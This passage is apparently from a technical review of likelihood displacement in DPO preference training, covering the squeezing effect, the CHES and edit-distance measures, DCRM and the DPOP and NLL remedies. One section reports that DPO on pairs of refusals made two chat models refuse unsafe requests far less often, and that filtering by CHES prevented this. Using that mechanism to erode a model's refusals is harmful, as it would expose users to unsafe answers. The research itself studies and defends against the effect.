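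| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The chosen token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96. Probability went to words with a different meaning only when the chosen and rejected tokens were near-synonyms, which fits the theorem. When they were opposites, it went to variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Llama-3-8B, for example, moved almost all the probability of "Yes" to other spellings of "yes".

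These results are less alarming than they first appear because OLMo-1B moved only briefly towards the opposite answer, then settled on a different spelling of the right one. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average, and it was among the top gainers in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. By step 25, the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a space in front. By step 100, "no" and "No", each with a space in front, had gained 0.84 between them. With snapshots at only three points, it is unclear how much of the probability that "No" lost went to "Yes" and how much went directly to "no".

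In the other two models, words with a different meaning gained less consistently. "Yeah" was a top gainer in only one of Gemma-2B's ten runs, with a gain of 0.13. In Llama-3-8B, "Perhaps", "Maybe", "Never" and "No" were each a top gainer in one of five runs after five steps. By step 100, "Sure" had gained 0.86 on average and "No" in Gemma-2B had gained 0.84, although both were chosen tokens that had fallen earlier. The table gives the largest fall between any two steps of a run, so a token can fall sharply and still finish above its starting point. Such a run would not count as displacement under the formal definition.

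Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on base models without the initial fine-tuning, and only Gemma-2B shifted clearly to the opposite answer. When it was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in seven of ten runs within five steps. They also tried IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and the probability of "Yes" in OLMo-1B rose by 0.50 on average by step 25. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability in all ten of those runs. The shift can therefore occur with a loss other than DPO's and in models without the initial fine-tuning, but it depends heavily on the model and on when training stops.

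### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues' refusal training, which greatly lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, also had practical consequences. They wanted to make their two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They kept 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and trained on 85% of them.

For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model labeled each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal, and a separate reward model broke ties. Because both models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. After one pass of DPO, the models refused far less often:

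| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Some prompts that had produced two refusals before training now produced a harmful answer. The data rewarded only refusal, so the common trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this result.

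Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals made the models less safe even when they broke ties at random. The results were similar to those with the reward model's choices, so the harm doesn't seem to come from a flawed reward model preferring the more compliant of two refusals.

The single-token experiments are an incomplete guide to what happens with full responses. They suggest the simplest explanation, which is that DPO pushes one refusal down, the other falls with it, as with "No" and "Never", and compliance becomes more likely. But Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals, and in both cases the chosen responses lost probability and the refusal rate fell. If probability always moved to the opposite meaning, training on pairs of non-refusals should have made refusals more common. In that case, the lost probability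 must have gone largely to other non-refusals instead.

The learning rate may also have made the fall larger than in ordinary training. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the largest that still reduced the loss. That rate was fifty times the one in their single-prompt runs.

The responses in these pairs are similar in meaning, but the model wrote each one separately, even when two refusals open with the same stock apology. The experiment is good evidence that similar meaning can make DPO harmful, but it did not test lightly revised pairs, in which one changed word may reverse the meaning. Its results apply most directly to revisions that only polish the wording, such as a refusal rewritten to sound friendlier, because both responses still do the same thing and the training signal is the small difference between them.

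### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) give a different account of where the probability goes in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They observed that lowering the probability of an unlikely response mainly raises the probability of the response that is already most likely, while most others become less likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the softmax.

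Suppose the model has reached the year in the treaty sentence and wrongly favors "1920". A gradient step that only lowers the probability of "1918" reduces its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The score of "1920" rises the most, by enough that "1919" and "1921" also lose probability. The table shows the result for a step of size 1, assuming the scores can move freely.

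| Token | Before | After lowering "1918" alone | After lowering "1918" and raising "1919" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1920" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| "1919" (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| "1921" | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| "1918" (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The effect is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely. If the rejected token were instead "1920", the same step would lower its probability from 0.70 to 0.60 and raise the probabilities of all three other years.

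Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two standard preference datasets and tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rewordings of both, and other texts. During DPO, every response they tracked became less likely. To find where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice at each position in the chosen response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. The model was therefore assigning much more probability to its top choices, which Ren and Sutherland link to the repeated phrases that some models produce after preference training. Because the top choices can change during training and need not form a sensible sentence, the sum measures overconfidence but does not identify a single response that gained probability.

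They also tested the squeezing account by changing the training. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely. During DPO, other responses then lost probability more slowly and the top choices gained it more slowly, as the account predicts. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%.

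Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement, because the chosen token never loses probability in the fixed-embedding setting where Ren and Sutherland derived the effect. The last column of the table shows why. Pushing "1918" down raises the other scores, but pushing "1919" up cancels that general rise. "1920" now loses probability, and the probability of "1919" doubles.

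The cancellation is exact only when the same text precedes both tokens. Two separately written responses usually diverge early, and after that most downward pushes on the rejected response have no matching upward push. Lightly revised pairs share the text before the edit and have similar text after it, so most of the squeezing should cancel. If this inference is right, squeezing matters more for separately written responses than for light revisions.

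There is another reason to think so. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses squeezing to explain why DPO often works better with on-policy data, where the rejected response is more likely to start with a high probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that handle images and text, also links squeezing to "easy" rejected responses, which the model already separates well from the chosen ones. A draft that the model wrote and an editor lightly corrected is neither unlikely nor easy for the model to separate from its correction, at least when training begins.

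The refusal experiment, however, is hard to reconcile with squeezing as the main cause of displacement. Its responses were all on-policy, yet the chosen ones lost much of their probability. In the runs on human-labeled pairs, where the responses came from other models, the chosen responses gained probability. Squeezing alone would produce the opposite pattern, although the comparison is imperfect because the learning rates differed.

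Some later work, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treats displacement and squeezing as synonyms. That paper attributes the fall in the chosen response's probability to downward pushes that have an outsized effect in directions where the loss curves steeply. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, because displacement is the fall itself and squeezing is one account of which responses gain probability. Ren and Sutherland caution that the squeezing effect becomes more complicated when responses are long and when upward and downward pushes act together.

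### Few correct answers or many

Whether displacement does harm depends on how many of the alternative responses are acceptable. A mathematics problem usually has one correct result, so if a correct solution loses probability, most of the responses that could gain it are wrong. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic in such tasks, and they cite four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

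The argument is plausible but a little too strong, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways, and moving probability from one correct wording to another does no harm. The danger is greatest at the few tokens that decide whether the solution is right, such as a digit or a sign, where an alternative is rarely harmless. Corrected solutions often differ from the faulty originals at these tokens. Even when benchmark scores fall, displacement may not be the cause, since DPO changes much else about a model.

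A request for advice or a summary, by contrast, has many good answers, so when one loses probability, another can easily gain it. DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, and Razin and colleagues infer from this that displacement is often benign in that setting and needs no remedy. But having many good answers doesn't guarantee that the probability goes to one of them. In their refusal experiment, it went to harmful responses even though there are many acceptable ways to refuse.

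Lowering the probability of the rejected response may itself be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward push on preferred responses from its downward push on rejected ones and examines each during training. Its results suggest that the downward push may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning does to prompts unlike the training data. A remedy that weakens this push could therefore make DPO generalize less well to such prompts.

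### Larger and newer models

The evidence for harmful displacement described here comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. It covers three model families and two loss functions, so the effect does not depend on one training setup. But the shift to opposite answers varied across the three families, so it is risky to assume that a much larger model would behave the same way.

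Researchers still treat displacement as a problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites both the "No" and "Never" result and the loss of refusals as motivation, and tests a remedy on newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3. It reports better scores than existing methods and changes in likelihood consistent with less displacement. The tests used ordinary preference data, so they don't show whether these newer models would also lose their refusals after training on pairs of similar refusals. Repeating the refusal experiment on them would take little compute, since it needs only a few hundred prompts, two sampled responses for each, and one pass of DPO.

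## Can edit distance or embedding similarity tell which pairs are at risk?

A developer who could spot risky pairs before training could remove them or treat them differently. In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed a simple warning sign, a small normalized edit distance, which means that few insertions, deletions and substitutions separate the two responses relative to their length. Razin and colleagues accept that such pairs can cause displacement in controlled settings, but they found that on two ordinary preference datasets, edit distance did not predict it, while their own measure, centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* lists both papers among several that attribute displacement to similar pairs, and notes that they measure similarity differently.

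Edit distance marks all lightly revised pairs as risky, but CHES gives them scores close to zero, which can count as high or average depending on the version of the score.

### What edit distance leaves out

Displacement depends on which response is labeled as chosen, but edit distance doesn't. As the earlier gradient examples showed, swapping the labels can make both responses more likely instead of less likely. A measure that ignores the labels can therefore help predict that the two probabilities will move together, but not whether they will rise or fall.

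Edit distance also ignores where the edit is. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens contains one wrong token. The normalized distance to the corrected answer is 0.01 wherever the error is. If the error comes first, the 99 tokens of shared suffix could each lose a little probability in the way that Yuan and colleagues describe, but if it comes last, there is no shared suffix. The number of shared tokens after the edit should therefore be a better warning sign than edit distance, if their account of the suffix is right.

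Finally, edit distance doesn't depend on the model. The treaty pair has the same edit distance whether the model already gives "1919" a much higher probability than "1918" or gives "1918" the higher probability, but training on the pair would have very different effects in the two cases.

### How CHES follows from the theory

Razin and colleagues derive CHES from their theorem about responses with several tokens. For training on a single pair, the theorem gives the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes as a positive factor times

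m + s − P + Q

The term m is never negative. The term s depends on the unembeddings of the first tokens at which the responses differ, and it covers the effect seen with "No" and "Never". P and Q depend on the hidden embeddings:

P = Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼₖ · (hⱼ⁺ · hₖ⁻)

Q = Σⱼ Σₖ bⱼₖ · (hⱼ⁺ · hₖ⁺)

Here hⱼ⁺ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the j-th token of the chosen response, and hₖ⁻ is the corresponding embedding for the k-th token of the rejected response. P compares every position in the chosen response with every position in the rejected one, and Q compares the chosen response's positions with each other. When the coefficients are positive, similarity between the two responses makes the chosen one less likely, while similarity within the chosen response makes it more likely.

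The coefficients a and b lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions. Each coefficient compares two positions and is the inner product of two lists, one for each position. A position's list has an entry for every token, which is 1 minus the model's predicted probability for the token that actually comes next and 0 minus the predicted probability for any other token.

Across three models and two datasets, an average of more than 69% of the coefficients were positive. Razin and colleagues therefore simplify by setting them all to one. Each double sum then becomes an inner product of two single sums. If H⁺ is the sum of the chosen response's hidden embeddings and H⁻ the sum of the rejected response's, P − Q becomes

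CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability. Suppose the summed embeddings are (2, 1) for the chosen response and (3, 1) for the rejected one. Their inner product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and |H⁺|² is 5, so the score is 7 − 5 = 2. Swapping the labels changes the score to 7 − 10 = −3 but leaves the edit distance the same.

Computing CHES takes one forward pass over the dataset, in which the model processes each response without learning from it. However, the score describes the model before training, and the theorem describes the change at one instant. *ECHO* (2026) attributes a collapse in vocabulary to a shared offset that builds up in many hidden states during preference training. If so, the embeddings probably shift as training goes on, which may make an early score less accurate.

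### Longer responses and the normalized score

CHES is sensitive to length because it uses sums over tokens, which usually grow with the number of tokens. For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset, Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. When the rejected response is longer, H⁺ · H⁻ has more of these positive terms than |H⁺|² does, and the score rises.

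In one of their examples, a pair among the ten highest-scoring for Llama-3-8B answers a word problem about birdhouses, and the chosen response has 210 tokens while the rejected one has 425. In another, a low-scoring pair for OLMo-1B describes an airplane seating chart, with 483 tokens in the chosen response and 93 in the rejected one.

If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, CHES would depend only on the token counts of the preferred and rejected responses, n⁺ and n⁻, and would equal n⁺ · (n⁻ − n⁺). The birdhouse pair would score 210 × 215 = 45,150, and the seating-chart pair would score 483 × (−390) = −188,370. Real embeddings differ, but *ECHO* cites several earlier findings that hidden states share a common mean and a few dominant directions.

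To keep length from biasing the selection of data, Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalized score:

normalized CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ / (n⁺ · n⁻) − |H⁺|² / (n⁺)²

The normalized score uses the same formula with average embeddings in place of sums. If the chosen response in the example above has two tokens and the rejected one has three, the normalized score is 7/6 − 5/4, or about −0.08. The raw score was 2, so length alone can change the sign.

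### A test on ordinary preference data

Razin and colleagues tested the raw CHES score on 5,000 randomly selected pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 human-preference pairs from AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by this score and took five groups of 512, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group for one pass and recorded how the mean log-probability of that group's chosen responses changed.

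They repeated the procedure with two alternative rankings, one based on normalized edit distance and the other on the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. These embeddings are the vectors the model computes after processing each complete response.

On UltraFeedback, CHES ranked the groups in exactly the right order for every model. The higher a group's score, the more log-probability its chosen responses lost, and in low-scoring groups the chosen responses became more likely. Neither edit distance nor embedding similarity predicted the outcome. In almost all of the groups they defined, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few decreases were small. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and when training with IPO instead of DPO.

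This is strong evidence that CHES can find the groups that lose the most in ordinary data. The order held across three models and two datasets, and each UltraFeedback result is an average of three runs. The evidence about individual pairs is weaker because each group contained 512 pairs that influenced each other during training. Kim and colleagues call this influence "semantic spillover", and a score computed from one pair at a time cannot capture it.

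The test also doesn't show how much of CHES's success comes from response length. Neither rival ranking used the difference in token count, which can be computed without a model. That difference is plausibly linked to displacement, because the chosen response can fall only if the rejected gradient is larger, and longer responses often have larger gradients. If length explains most of the result, CHES will be much less useful for lightly revised pairs, whose token counts are nearly equal. Adding a ranking by difference in token count to the test would show how much the embeddings contribute.

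The failure of the last-embedding measure shows that similarity inside the model is not enough on its own to identify the pairs at risk. Like edit distance, this measure gives the same value when the labels are swapped. It also uses only the model's state after the last token, whereas CHES combines the states from which the model predicted each token.

### Filtering the refusal data

The second test asked whether removing high-scoring pairs prevents harm. Razin and colleagues returned to the refusal data, on which DPO had made two chat models refuse unsafe requests less often. They ranked the pairs by normalized CHES and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. They compared this filter with two other approaches:

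- **An added supervised term.** They trained on all the original pairs with an NLL term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. They tried three weights for it and used the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.
- **"Gold" pairs.** They trained on the human-labeled pairs described earlier, each of which combines a refusal with a non-refusal.

All three prevented the loss of refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rates more than the NLL term did, even though the term's weight had been tuned for this purpose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rates fell again when more than 15% were kept.

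The low-scoring pairs usually contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher, which agrees with the finding that training on either kind alone reduced refusals. CHES scores reflected this intuitive distinction even though they were computed without refusal labels. But a developer who has those labels could just keep the mixed pairs, and the experiment doesn't show that CHES would select better ones.

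The filtered dataset was also very small: 5% of about 370 training pairs, or about 18. With a batch size of 32, one pass over those pairs takes a single update, compared with about twelve for the full set, so there is less training in which displacement can occur. This cannot be the whole explanation, because filtering increased refusals rather than just preserving them. Training on 18 randomly selected pairs would have separated the benefit of choosing the right pairs from the effect of training less.

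### Does this refute the claim about edit distance?

The percentile test shows that normalized edit distance predicts displacement poorly in ordinary preference data. It provides much less evidence about pairs in which one response is a corrected copy of the other, because the data may have contained few such pairs.

It is unclear how many near-copies the two datasets contained. The most similar group had 512 pairs, about a tenth of the UltraFeedback sample and a twentieth of AlpacaFarm. UltraFeedback mostly pairs responses that different models wrote separately, though it has some near-copies, such as the two sentences about Dan. *DCRM* sampled new responses to the same prompts from several models, and its datasets had average edit distances of 370 to 542 tokens. If the original responses differ by similar amounts, even the most similar tenth may be mostly pairs with many differences.

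The training runs may also have been too short to show a slow decline. One pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32 takes only 16 updates. Near-identical pairs change the model very little with each update, so their preferred responses could lose more probability over a longer run.

The two findings are compatible. Small edits may cause displacement under the controlled conditions that Pal and colleagues studied, even though edit distance fails to rank pairs by risk in a general dataset. Razin and colleagues also distinguish between controlled and general settings. Testing the claim about lightly revised pairs directly would require training on a dataset of such pairs and varying the size of the edit.

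### How CHES scores a near-copy

It would be natural to assume that CHES gives its highest scores to near-identical responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) encourages this reading when it describes the score as a way to flag pairs whose "embedding proximity" drives harmful displacement. But the formula can also be written as

CHES = H⁺ · (H⁻ − H⁺)

If the two responses are identical, the difference in brackets is zero and so is the score. The score is positive only when H⁻ extends further than H⁺ in the direction of H⁺, which is common when the rejected response is longer.

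Identical responses score zero, which is somewhere in the middle of the range for raw scores but is the highest possible normalized score if the two average embeddings have the same norm. Raw scores range from large negative values, when the chosen response is much longer, to large positive ones, when the rejected response is much longer. If both average embeddings have norm a and the angle between them is θ, the normalized score is a² · (cos θ − 1), which is never above zero. Equal norms are plausible for long responses, because averaging over many tokens leaves mainly what the hidden states have in common.

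The following made-up pairs have average embeddings of length 1:

| Pair | Tokens, chosen / rejected | Cosine | Raw CHES | Normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 200 / 200 | 0.999 | −40 | −0.001 |
| Separate answers, rejected one longer | 200 / 400 | 0.9 | 32,000 | −0.1 |
| Separate answers, chosen one longer | 400 / 200 | 0.9 | −88,000 | −0.1 |

The near-copy ranks second by the raw score and first by the normalized one. A filter that keeps only low normalized scores would remove almost every lightly revised pair from a mixed dataset, while a filter on the raw score would keep many of them. This is an inference from the formulas and the assumption about average embeddings, and neither test above shows which ranking would be right for near-copies.

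CHES may also be a poor way to rank lightly revised pairs against one another. Both responses have the same text up to the edited word, so their hidden embeddings are identical up to that point, including the one from which the model predicts the edited word. In the treaty pair, six of the eight embeddings are identical, and only those for "near" and "Paris" can make the score nonzero.

If only the last token differs, no embeddings differ and the score is zero, whatever the two tokens are. The score is also zero for all single-token responses, unless the calculation includes the marker that ends a response. CHES therefore cannot distinguish preferring "No" over "Never" from preferring "Yes" over "No", although the two cases had very different results. The theorem accounts for these cases through the term s, which CHES omits.

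Setting the coefficients to one causes a further problem. In the earlier treaty example, the probabilities at the edited position were 0.3 for "1919" and 0.6 for "1918", and the probability of "near" was 0.6 after "1919" and 0.5 after "1918". Suppose one other year has the remaining 0.1, "near" has a single competitor, all hidden embeddings have length 1, and the cosine between the two embeddings for "near" is 0.9. The table includes only the terms that compare each position with itself or with its counterpart in the other response.

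| Position | a | b | Push with the actual coefficients | Push with coefficients of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year | −0.44 | 0.86 | 0.86 + 0.44 = +1.30 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "near" | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 − 0.36 = −0.04 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.10 |

With the actual coefficients, the corrected year gains probability and the suffix loses a little, as in the earlier calculation. Setting the coefficients to one removes the year's gain and makes the suffix appear to gain. Errors like these may average out over thousands of comparisons when the two responses are long and written separately, but they could make up much of the score for a near-copy, because most of the other terms cancel.

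Keeping the actual coefficients would avoid this problem. The forward pass that produces the embeddings also produces the probabilities needed to calculate the coefficients, so this would require more arithmetic and memory but no extra training. The score would still omit the effects of the unembeddings and of other pairs, but it would at least reflect the edited token.

### DCRM and the case for small differences

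*DCRM* proposes a measure that rewards pairs for being close together. Its authors, Huang and Goyal, argue that a good pair differs a lot in quality and little in everything else, so that training has few irrelevant differences to pick up, such as writing style. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

where r is the chosen response's score from a reward model minus the rejected one's, e is the edit distance in tokens, and p is the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities under the reference model. The 1 prevents division by zero.

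A lightly revised pair can score very well on DCRM. For the Llama-2-7B chat model's own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, the average edit distance was 427 and the average log-probability gap was 32, so the denominator is about 460. In the treaty pair, the edit distance is 1 and the gap is about 0.7 if it comes only from the year, so the denominator is about 2.7. With the same reward margin, the treaty pair's DCRM would be about 170 times higher.

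Huang and Goyal trained three small chat models with DPO on datasets with different average DCRM. Average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the change in a model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.55 for the log-probability gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone, so smaller edit distances were associated with larger improvements.

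They also used DCRM to choose new pairs from existing pools of responses. For Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the average edit distance between the model's own responses from 434 to 356 tokens and improved its benchmark results. But both distances are far larger than a one-word correction. The benefit of a higher DCRM also leveled off within the range they tested, so the treaty pair's enormous score would not necessarily bring an equally large improvement.

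These results and the warning about small edits can both be true because they concern different outcomes. DCRM predicted how well the trained models answered questions, while Pal and colleagues and Razin and colleagues studied the probability of the chosen responses. When displacement is benign, a model can assign less probability to the chosen responses and still give better answers. The source of the responses may also explain part of the correlation, because pairs from a single model had smaller distances than pairs from two different models and usually led to better results.

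### Alternative measures

Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES also helps with general instruction following. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, question whether developers should discard difficult pairs at all. They found that such pairs harm DPO but are useful for supervised fine-tuning, so their method applies DPO to the easy pairs and fine-tunes on the chosen responses of the difficult ones.

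One paper uses a simpler measure of difficulty than CHES, the gap between the ratings that an AI judge gave the two responses. This needs no extra computation when the dataset already includes the ratings. The paper divided UltraFeedback into three parts by this gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on pairs with larger gaps produced higher AlpacaEval win rates, while training on pairs with small gaps produced slower learning and smaller margins.

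Pang and colleagues suggest that displacement may be why small gaps are harmful. Their comparison of the three parts can't confirm this, because they tracked the loss, the reward accuracy and the margin, none of which shows whether the chosen response became less likely. A small rating gap is also weak evidence that two responses have similar wording. Two completely different answers can have the same rating, and a one-word correction can turn a bad answer into a good one. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap below 1, and in some of them the judge may simply have preferred the wrong response.

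*ComPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative to DPO for noisy preference data, measures similarity using the two responses' log-likelihoods and splits the data at a threshold of 3. The paper describes this measure as weaker but easy to compute. It reports less displacement with its own training method, but that result does not show how well the measure would predict displacement under DPO.

For lightly revised pairs, the log-likelihood gap can separate cases that have the same edit distance. If the model gives "1919" a probability of 0.3 and "1918" a probability of 0.6, the gap at the year is 0.7, well below the threshold. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.001, the gap is 6.8. The edit distance is 1 in both cases, but the model has much left to learn from the correction only in the first.

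| Measure | What it needs | Cost | What it has predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized edit distance | The two texts | Very low, no model | Displacement in the controlled settings of Pal and colleagues, but not in UltraFeedback or AlpacaFarm |
| Inner product of last embeddings | The model to be trained | One forward pass | No reliable prediction of displacement in the same two datasets |
| Raw CHES | The model to be trained | One forward pass | The order of displacement across groups of 512 pairs |
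| Normalized CHES | The model to be trained | One forward pass | Which refusal pairs to keep so that refusals increase, with about 18 pairs left |
| Log-probability gap | The reference model | One forward pass, probabilities only | Improvement on AlpacaEval (correlation −0.55) |
| Rating gap | A rating for each response | None if the dataset includes ratings | AlpacaEval win rates after DPO |
| DCRM | The texts, the reference model and a reward model | A forward pass through each model | Improvement on AlpacaEval (correlation 0.59) |

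## Does DPO-Positive, or another change to the loss, stop the drop?

Several changes to the DPO loss keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, at least in small experiments. It is much less clear that they improve the model's answers. In one direct comparison on ordinary preference data, two of the best-known changes scored well below plain DPO.

### The DPO-Positive penalty

Pal and colleagues, who suggested edit distance as a warning sign, also proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP). Let Δ⁺ be the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model, and Δ⁻ the same change for the rejected response, so that the margin m is Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. The DPOP loss, as Pang and colleagues reproduce it, is

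loss = −log σ(β · [Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ · max(0, −Δ⁺)])

The first two terms in the square brackets are the ordinary margin, and the third is a penalty. In the penalty, max(0, −Δ⁺) is how far the chosen response's log-probability has fallen below its reference level, or zero if it has not fallen, and λ is the weight on that fall. If the log-probability has fallen by 4 and λ is 1.5, the penalty subtracts 6 from the margin.

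While the penalty is active, the two terms containing Δ⁺ combine, and the square brackets contain (1 + λ) · Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. One step of gradient descent then changes the parameters by

C · ((1 + λ) · g_w − g_l)

where C has the same form as in DPO, with the penalized margin in place of m. The penalty therefore multiplies the chosen gradient by 1 + λ and leaves the rejected gradient alone. The effect on the chosen response is

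change in chosen log-probability ≈ C · ((1 + λ) · |g_w|² − g_w · g_l)

which is positive if λ is greater than (g_w · g_l) / |g_w|² − 1. This is the weighted gradient condition of Yuan and colleagues, with a weight ratio of 1 + λ.

In the earlier example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), λ must therefore be greater than 1. The table shows one step with the penalty active and C set to 1.

| λ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
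|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | +4 | +7 | −3 |

With λ = 1.5, the chosen response rises by 0.5 and the rejected one stays level. The protection reduces the margin's growth by three quarters, from 2 to 0.5. With λ = 5, the original setting of Pal and colleagues according to *Rethinking DPO*, both responses rise and the margin shrinks. The loss still improves because it multiplies the chosen response's recovery by six.

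For any pair, the margin changes by

C · (|g_w − g_l|² − λ · (g_w · g_l − |g_w|²))

The term multiplied by λ is positive exactly when plain DPO would make the chosen response less likely, so on a single pair, the penalty slows the growth of the margin only when the penalty is needed.

This affects lightly revised pairs more than others. In the earlier near-copy, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (1.1, 0.1), while the penalty is active, any λ above 0.1 stops the chosen response from becoming less likely, but any λ above 0.2 also shrinks the margin. With λ = 2.5, the chosen response rises by 2.4 and the rejected one by 2.63. Most of the update goes to text that the two responses share, and very little to the correction. This follows from the formula, and none of the experiments below tests it on near-copies.

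### When the penalty switches off

Training starts from the reference model, where Δ⁺ and the penalty are both zero, so the first step is an ordinary DPO step. If that step lowers the chosen response's probability, the penalty becomes active and pushes the probability back up. The penalty disappears once the probability returns to its reference level.

Suppose the gradients in the first example stay constant and λ is 5. Four plain steps lower the chosen response's log-probability by 4, and one penalized step restores it. The margin grows by 4 × 2 − 3 = 5 over these five steps, or 1 per step. With λ = 1.5, two penalized steps undo one plain step, and the margin again grows by 1 per step. A large λ keeps the chosen response closer to its reference level from the moment it falls, but in this simplified case the margin still grows at half the average rate it does under DPO.

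So the penalty works like a floor at the reference level. It doesn't lift the chosen response above that level or protect earlier gains, so a response that has risen by 10 can fall by 10 before the penalty applies. A small test in *Rethinking DPO*, by Cho and colleagues, fits this account. They trained a tiny network on four prompts with four possible responses each. DPOP stopped the chosen responses from becoming less likely but hardly made them more likely, and for one prompt the chosen response's probability barely changed.

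DPOP penalizes a preferred response only when its log-probability falls below the reference level, so it may help little with a correction that the reference model found improbable. If the reference model gives "1919" a probability of 0.05, DPOP adds no penalty for leaving it there. The penalty also depends only on the response's total log-probability, so the log-probability of "1919" could fall by 1 while that of the shared words rises by 1, and the penalty would stay at zero.

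### An added supervised term

A simpler remedy adds ordinary supervised learning on the chosen response. The loss becomes the DPO loss plus α times the negative log-likelihood, −log π(y⁺ | x), and the resulting step is

η · [β · σ(−β · m) · (g_w − g_l) + α · g_w]

The NLL term has the same effect on the direction of the step as a DPOP penalty with λ = α / (β · σ(−β · m)). Unlike the penalty, it never switches off, and its relative strength changes during training. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the equivalent λ is 20 at the start, when σ(−β · m) is 0.5, and about 60 when the margin m reaches 16. Cho and colleagues also object that the DPO part fades as the margin grows, while the NLL part keeps its full weight.

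In the example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the chosen response becomes more likely and the margin also grows only if the equivalent λ is between 1 and 2. That requires an α between 0.05 and 0.1 at the start of training and between 0.017 and 0.034 at a margin of 16, so no fixed α works at both points. This may matter little in practice, since a pair with a large margin can lose some of it without much harm, but it shows why the term is hard to tune.

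Values of α from different papers are also not directly comparable, because some implementations sum the supervised loss over the response's tokens and others average it, as Pang and colleagues do in their method. For a 200-token response, an α of 1 on the averaged loss is equivalent to an α of 0.005 on the summed loss.

Cho and colleagues compared the losses by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. With each of DPOP, the NLL term and their own method, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The NLL term drove the chosen responses' probability towards 100% and left the model almost as far from the reference model as DPO did.

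They also asked each of these models to solve x² + 3 = 12. The DPO model kept repeating one equation, and the NLL model wrote a string of meaningless fractions. The DPOP model wrote a fluent solution with the wrong answer, 0.8. Only the model trained with their method found the correct answers, 3 and −3. One prompt is weak evidence, and the learning rate was at least fifty times higher than in their main experiments. Still, two of the three models that had learned to favor the chosen responses failed to solve an easy equation.

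### Limiting the rejected response's influence

The method that Cho and colleagues propose, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), leaves the chosen term alone and limits what the model can gain by lowering the rejected response. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and its reference probability:

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ⁺ − log(μ · e^Δ⁻ + 1 − μ)])

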